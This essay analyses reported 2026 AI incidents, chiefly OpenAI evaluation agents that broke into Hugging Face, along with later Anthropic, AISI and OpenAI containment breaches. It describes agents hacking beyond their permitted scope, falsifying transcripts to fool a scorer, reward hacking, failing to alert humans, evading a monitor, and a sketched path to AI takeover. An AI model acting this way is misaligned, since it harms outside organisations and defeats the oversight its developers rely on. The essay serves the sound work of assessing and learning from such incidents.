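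Each new account made the incident look worse. The same happened with Fukushima, when Japan's regulator raised the accident's severity rating three weeks after most of the radiation had escaped. These cases don't show that every AI incident will follow this pattern, because people investigate the alarming ones most thoroughly. But on July 21 an analyst had a specific reason to expect later accounts to be worse, because the company supplying the facts had not noticed the attack while it was happening.

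### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Many security engineers thought the incident was mostly a result of bad engineering. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for running models trained to attack software in an environment that wasn't built for hostile code, with a shared service that every agent could reach. Browser designers have assumed for years that attackers will eventually escape a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs), so they add further barriers to limit the damage. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the defenses are familiar ones, such as short-lived credentials.

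This explanation is right about how the agents got out, which is partly good news because engineers know how to fix such problems. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. Accounting software on the same badly isolated network would not have left it. The July 7 restart also casts doubt on the view that better engineering is enough, since OpenAI had just repaired the known weaknesses and the agents found others within about a day.

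Higgins went further in October, writing that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'". The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take control of another company's machines, which is hacking on any normal definition, even if the path was logical. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning.

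### Was it a marketing story?

Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She meant that OpenAI had underplayed the incident, though people have taken her to mean that it exaggerated (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). She objected to the word "partnership" when one company had caught another's bots breaking in, and to coverage of "rogue" models instead of "what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point, saying that if a chemical company's product ate through its container, the public would demand stronger safeguards, not marvel at the new chemical.

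Other critics thought the story flattered everyone involved. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, who found the public relations "a little too clean" because OpenAI got to show off a frighteningly capable model and Hugging Face got to promote open, collaborative safety. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said the real story was recklessness, because OpenAI had removed guardrails, isolated the models poorly and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them.

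Some people on social media made a stronger claim, that the whole event was a stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this ridiculous, since the police were involved and OpenAI had failed to notice for days. Later disclosures make the claim even less plausible, because a company inventing a story to advertise its models would be unlikely to add that its staff had looked into the problem two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

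The criticism of the framing is much more convincing. An announcement can exaggerate a model's power and play down its owner's negligence in the same sentence, so it may contain both threat inflation and threat deflation. Readers can correct for this by giving less weight to the adjectives and asking when events happened.

### Was it anything new?

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented. But we've been here before* (2026) blamed "human hubris, not rogue AI". In 2016, OpenAI had trained a model to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. The model learned to circle the same few targets, catching fire and hitting other boats, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Researchers have since collected dozens of cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. On this view, OpenAI should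 have expected its agents to cheat.

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a different kind of precedent, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Claude did about 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. People briefly paid attention to the campaign, then largely ignored it and the warnings that followed.

Both comparisons are fair, but each matches only part of the July event. The boat could not leave its game, and the spies chose the targets themselves. In July the same agents picked a target that nobody had given them and were skilled enough to break into it. MIT Technology Review's writer, who had spent years pushing back against AI scare stories, also thought the incident "crossed a line". A precedent can also be a reason for concern. If developers have known about reward hacking for ten years and it still turned up in a model that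 can attack companies, that is evidence that the problem is hard to fix.

### The serious warning, and "more than 50%"

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in August. Marcus, often a critic of claims about AI's power, agreed in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". In Platformer's view, the METR report showed that models had already advanced beyond their makers' ability to understand and control them.

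The most quoted assessment comes from Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote on August 28 that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the July attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She was giving her impression that the July attack was closer to a takeover than to those reward hacks, in which single agents did things such as editing the tests they had to pass. She was not estimating that a takeover is more than 50% likely.

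Two days later she explained that she was thinking about how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. She thought another jump of the same size might lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months. The agents could then recruit newer models, gain control of the company's AI development, and eventually seize power from governments that had come to depend on AI.

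The halfway figure is hard to use, because nobody has a unit for measuring the distance and the remaining steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. Two people could agree that July was "halfway" and still disagree widely about the chance of takeover. Suppose four steps remain: setting up the hidden operation, recruiting newer models, controlling the company and taking power from governments. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance gets a 41% chance of takeover, while someone who gives the first 50% and the others 20% each gets 0.4%.

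Cotra's explanation is more useful than the number because part of it can be checked. If independent testers find by the end of February 2027 that leading agents still can't keep a hidden operation running, she was wrong about the next step. Her view also deserves some weight because she read the evidence closely and had expected something much milder. A fair objection is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were hiding from people or planning beyond the test. Cotra answers that they could easily have hidden from people if they had focused on that. For now, her view is a judgment about future agents, and what happened in July is only indirect evidence for it.

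### Rating the incident on each scale

The ratings in the table apply each scale's published definition to the facts known at the end of August. No regulator or company has endorsed them.

| Scale or rule | Likely result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scale, by analogy | 2 or 3 of 7 | Several safeguards failed, with little outside harm |
| Torino scale, by analogy | No rating | Nobody has an agreed probability of catastrophe |
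| Older CSET levels | Below "critical" | Nobody came close to dying |
| MIT and Delphi harm scales | 1 for injury, 2 or 3 for financial loss | The full cost isn't public |
| Gomez and Machado's criteria | Escalate | The developer lost control of its models |
| METR's agent scale | High for overreach, lower for deception | Agents attacked an outside company |
| OpenAI's "critical" cyber threshold | Disputed | Whether the victims' systems count as hardened and critical |
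| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | No clear harm of a listed kind |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably reportable | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not reportable | No death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Doesn't apply | Not yet in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Disputed | Whether the agents were still in a test |

The results range from "not reportable" to "escalate at once", mainly because some rules measure harm and others measure what the AI system did. If the agents had broken into a hospital in the same way and a patient had died as a result, the incident would clearly meet the EU's and California's definitions, even though the models and OpenAI's controls would be the same. Gomez and Machado's criteria would give the same result in both cases.

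Even with the harm scales, people can disagree about whose costs to include. METR estimated that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which is 40% of the $1 million threshold for level 3 on the Delphi scale. Adding the costs of the outside security firms, the rebuilt systems and the halted training very probably brings the total above $1 million. But much of that is OpenAI's spending on its own response, and counting it as harm would give a careful company a worse rating than one that did nothing.

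The dispute over OpenAI's threshold is about wording. Under the company's safety framework, a model's cyber abilities are "critical" if it can, without human help, develop working attacks of every severity level against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Platformer wrote that this "seems to be what happened", and OpenAI didn't answer when asked. But the definition requires more than the incident showed. The agents found and used a handful of previously unknown flaws, which falls short of attacks on "many" systems, and a website for sharing AI models isn't critical in the way a power grid is. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that met the threshold until suitable safeguards were specified, and it did roughly that when it stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25. It later wrote that its next models, the Astra class, "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

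Under California's law, only the deception clause could apply. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined to fool the automated scorer. A regulator could argue that deceiving a developer's scorer is deceiving the developer, and that a test of hacking ability isn't "designed to elicit" false records. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small experiments and didn't by themselves show a higher risk of catastrophe. The federal bill is ambiguous in a different way, because the agents began inside a structured test and did the damage outside it.

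The EU's Code allows five days for reporting a serious breach, so the deadline depends on the starting date. If the five days ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face's servers, a report was due on July 25. If the compromise that OpenAI confirmed on July 5 already counted as a serious breach, the report was due on July 10, the day before the attack. A report might not have stopped the attack, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask why the evaluation was running again.

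### Capability, motive and safeguards

*Capability* is the least disputed part of the incident. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company, without access to its source code and faster than most human teams could have. A day after the announcement, Barry (2026) argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that researchers already expected leading models to be able to do this, based on benchmarks and expert assessments. Anyone who had followed those results should therefore have changed their view of the models' hacking skills only slightly.

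The agents' cooperation was more surprising. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others. They also got in one another's way, and one agent complained that another was ignoring its requests to pause. No published evidence shows that they copied a model's weights out of OpenAI or resisted an attempt to shut them down.

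The evidence about the models' motive changed between July and August. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the models had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so most of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the models gained nothing from the attack.

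That fits the view of Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), that the system hadn't "gone rogue" but had cheated at what it was told to do. The agents showed no hostility to Hugging Face and no long-term plan. Some observers take comfort from this, or from the argument that software has no intentions. Platformer replied that a company whose data has been stolen won't much care whether the thief was sentient. Still, the agents' narrow goal reduces the chance of some worse outcomes. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that a similar attack on a bank or hospital with weaker security could have done far more harm, but these agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it held information about their test. A hospital would be at risk mainly if it had something that agents needed for a task.

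Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training may have made things worse. OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, and it found that the prototype's training had rewarded similar cheating. Some agents refused to join in, one because the attack was "clearly unethical", but Platformer reported that investigators found none that alerted a human. Test designers can easily remove broken tasks, but customers will also ask agents to do things that can't be done.

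The failures of *safeguards* are the best documented. OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is believable, but staff did receive an alert on June 27 and let the test go on. A newer rule would probably have helped more. It requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the run would have stopped in June, because the responders had found that the alarm was real.

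Turning off some safeguards was defensible in itself. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, argued in a comment reprinted by Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI deserves credit for testing models with fewer restrictions, because that is how people learn what the models can do. OpenAI later found that its normal product settings can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. That may not be enough at OpenAI's scale. If 4% of runs attacked infrastructure without those settings and 0.04% with them, 30,000 runs would still include about 12 attacks.

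### Facts that would change the assessment

The most important unknown is what else the agents did inside OpenAI between July 13 and July 19. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out stolen weights or a hidden operation that kept running, though he doubted either had happened. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuilt the affected cluster. If investigators found that agents had kept access after that, or had run copies of themselves elsewhere, the incident would belong with self-spreading hazards. Even the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting project said such a finding would raise their estimates tenfold. An independent review of those six days that found nothing would be a good reason to worry less.

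The seriousness of the incident also depends on what ended the attack. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out, but METR found that many agents' runs had stopped early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. If Hugging Face's defenses would have stopped the attack anyway, similar companies are probably safer than they look, but if the agents mostly ran out of time, the outcome was largely luck.

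Shlegeris suspects that some of the models never had ordinary alignment training. This still matters for the prototype, but less for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that presumably did. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private data, though with reduced safeguards. If the same behavior appeared in customers' everyday work with all the safeguards on, it would be much harder to blame on an unusual test. If OpenAI gave Sol thousands of impossible tasks under normal settings and it nearly always stopped and reported that the task was impossible, the July attack would look much more like a product of how OpenAI ran this evaluation.

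## Other AI alarms checked against what followed

The first accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion made it look milder than it was, but other AI alarms have gone differently. We can ask the same three questions about four of them: what people said at first, which comparison case led them to say it, and what later facts showed.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs, and declined to release the full version. It warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. OpenAI immediately released a version less than a tenth of the size, and larger ones in May and August. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Press coverage was less cautious and usually summarized the decision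 as "too dangerous to release".

OpenAI compared GPT-2 with deepfakes, the faked images and videos that were already making people distrust what they saw. It also compared GPT-2 with flaws in computer security, which researchers often keep quiet until someone has fixed them. That comparison fits poorly, because no fix would make convincing fake text harmless. Delaying the full model's release gave OpenAI time to build a detector that caught about 95% of the model's output. But the delay couldn't last long, and in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the model.

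OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its researchers had found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no actual misuse there. Holding back the full model also offered little protection by then. In a Cornell University survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version already available.

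The feared misuse was possible, though. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a public version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up 55% of all the comments on the government's website, and volunteers couldn't distinguish them from human ones. Weiss then told officials what he had done.

Hardly anyone had the full model before November, so the lack of misuse until then is weak evidence that it was safe. No wave of misuse is known to have followed the release, which is much better evidence and suggests that OpenAI was wrong to worry so much about GPT-2 itself.

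People used later models in the ways OpenAI had predicted. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. That year, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on about 100 people. Emails that AI had written and personalized got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as emails by human experts. The rate for generic emails was 12%.

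So the concern was wrong about this model. Calling it early about the technology is generous, because OpenAI gave no date or scale that could have proved the concern wrong, and none of the five campaigns had gained a large audience.

### The disclosures after July 2026

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to a break-in. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

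Reporters compared this incident to the July intrusion. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), made it sound like a second breakout, though the article explained the misconfiguration. Anthropic preferred to compare it to an ordinary operational failure. It argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and it was somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped when it realized its target was real.

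The models had used an open connection, so "escaped" was too strong a word, but Anthropic's own account was too mild. Some weeks later Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew its first explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Researchers had since restarted the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's original decision to stop had seemed encouraging, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

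Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude did the second stage of the scan, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning could cause one of the company's monitoring systems to wrongly classify an attack as simulated.

In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise (*Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, an agent invented identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Press coverage again overstated what happened. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI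 and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described agents "breaking out of safety tests", but AISI had deliberately given them internet access and said that none had escaped.

### What a measured rate adds

Someone who hears only that an agent misbehaved can't tell whether this happens in one run out of ten or one in a million. AISI reported the rate for one exercise, which was 10 in 122 runs, or 8.2%. That rate can also be used to test repairs. If AISI changed the exercise and the true rate stayed at 8.2%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 36 clean runs in a row.

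A rate also allows comparison between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. If the test conditions alone explained the behavior, the models should have had similar rates.

These numbers are less precise than they look. If the 122 runs were independent, the true overall rate would probably be between 4% and 14%. But one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have helped cause others.

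The rate also applies only to AISI's conditions. The exercise was very hard, the developers' filters against hacking were off, and nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden. Anthropic's first search gives a rate of 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is almost 2,000 times lower. Most of that gap probably exists because Anthropic looked for break-ins across a large and varied set of runs, while AISI counted any action beyond the limits of a single exercise. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent will misbehave for an ordinary customer.

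### How much the faulty tests explain

Faulty test design gave the agents their opportunity. Without the misconfiguration, Claude couldn't have reached the three organizations. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent think the task had no permitted solution. Security expert Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie grants a wish in a way the wisher forgot to rule out, so the comparison suggests writing more careful instructions.

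Better instructions would help, but they probably wouldn't be enough. Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, an improvement, but still a high rate. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

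The disclosures also aren't fully independent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by one contractor, Irregular, and OpenAI reported that its models had reached the internet through a misconfigured exercise from the same company. Those cases share a cause and should count as one cluster, but AISI's exercise and the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion were separate.

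Experts drew different lessons from these events, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* for *Scientific American*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who worried that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind them. Hobbhahn thought that similar behavior at several developers suggested a problem that is hard to solve, since they have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to fix it. Mitchell is right that people created the conditions. But Anthropic's reruns favor Hobbhahn, because the task stayed the same and the model mostly ignored evidence that should have stopped it.

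### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident as the first such breach the company had reported since it announced stronger safeguards on August 18.

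The event caused almost no harm. OpenAI rated it less severe than the earlier ones, and ChatGPT and other public services kept running, according to a September 29 report in *Beijing Business Today*. Anyone who compared it with a software fault would have closed the gap and restarted the run. OpenAI instead compared it with its own recent failures. It had tried that quick repair in July, and agents were back on the internet a day after the restart.

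How the safeguards performed also makes the response look more reasonable. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. A failed shutdown system is a reason to stop every run that depends on it, even if a gap in one filter might justify stopping only one.

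Suppose the pause cost $200 million and a serious attack by a more capable model would cost $10 billion. The pause was worth it if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least two percentage points. A reduction that large would be a lot to infer from a few messages to a chatbot, but it is more plausible after a second failure of containment and a failed shutdown. OpenAI also didn't know the extent of the problem. The research firm Transluce had found signs that one of OpenAI's agents may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn wrote.

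So the scope of the pause was proportionate to what OpenAI knew. Its length is harder to judge. OpenAI had promised to confirm that the gap was closed and to test its defenses by attacking them before restarting. Those were sensible conditions, but OpenAI also decided when it had met them.

Later changes suggest that the pause led to more than one fix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes frontier training with no live internet access, models that continually test the containment, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system works as described, it fixes the most worrying failure of September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, written during the pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. OpenAI took the idea from industries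 such as aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it can't yet match their rigor.

### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported panic buying. It was easy to make the frightening comparison to a coordinated attack after months of news about AI agents breaking into other people's systems.

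The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade and said that AI wasn't the cause. A later version of the article (Grantham-Philips et al.) mentions a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which readers could easily mistake for part of the same series of outages.

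AI may still have played an indirect part. AI tools are finding software flaws quickly, and organizations that rush to fix them sometimes break something. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a fix for the National Security Agency's outage. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects more outages of this kind.

Rushed repairs could produce a cluster of outages without a common attacker. If large outages happen independently, about 30 times a year, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year has five or more outages is about 2%. If hurried repairs doubled the number to 60 a year, the chance would be about 29%. A week with five or more outages is therefore some evidence that outages have become more common, but poor evidence that someone is coordinating them.

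### Signs that were visible early

The amount of harm was a bad guide to what each event revealed about AI. The November outages stranded travelers and delayed bank payments but showed little about what AI systems do. The September escape exposed two broken safeguards, though it harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

A more useful question was whether anyone had a record of a particular AI system doing what people feared. In the cases from July to September, investigators had transcripts and network logs. The suspicion in November rested on timing. With GPT-2, OpenAI had plenty of text showing what the model could write, but nobody had caught anyone misusing it.

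The concerns that lasted also held when conditions changed. Agents got out again after OpenAI strengthened its defenses, and Claude kept attacking when researchers gave it better evidence that its target was real. But the fears about GPT-2 itself faded once anyone could download it. Whether a concern holds under new conditions takes longer to see, but a company can often check within days by rerunning the task safely.

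Anthropic and Microsoft both offered an innocent explanation at first, so offering one didn't distinguish their cases. Only Anthropic has had to withdraw its explanation, but Microsoft's is just a few weeks old.

These four cases can't give a reliable error rate. They are useful comparisons because they differ, and the signs that separate them are easy to pick out once the outcomes are known. The rate is one in four if only the outages count as a false alarm, and two in four if GPT-2 counts as well. Even if the four were a random sample, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%.
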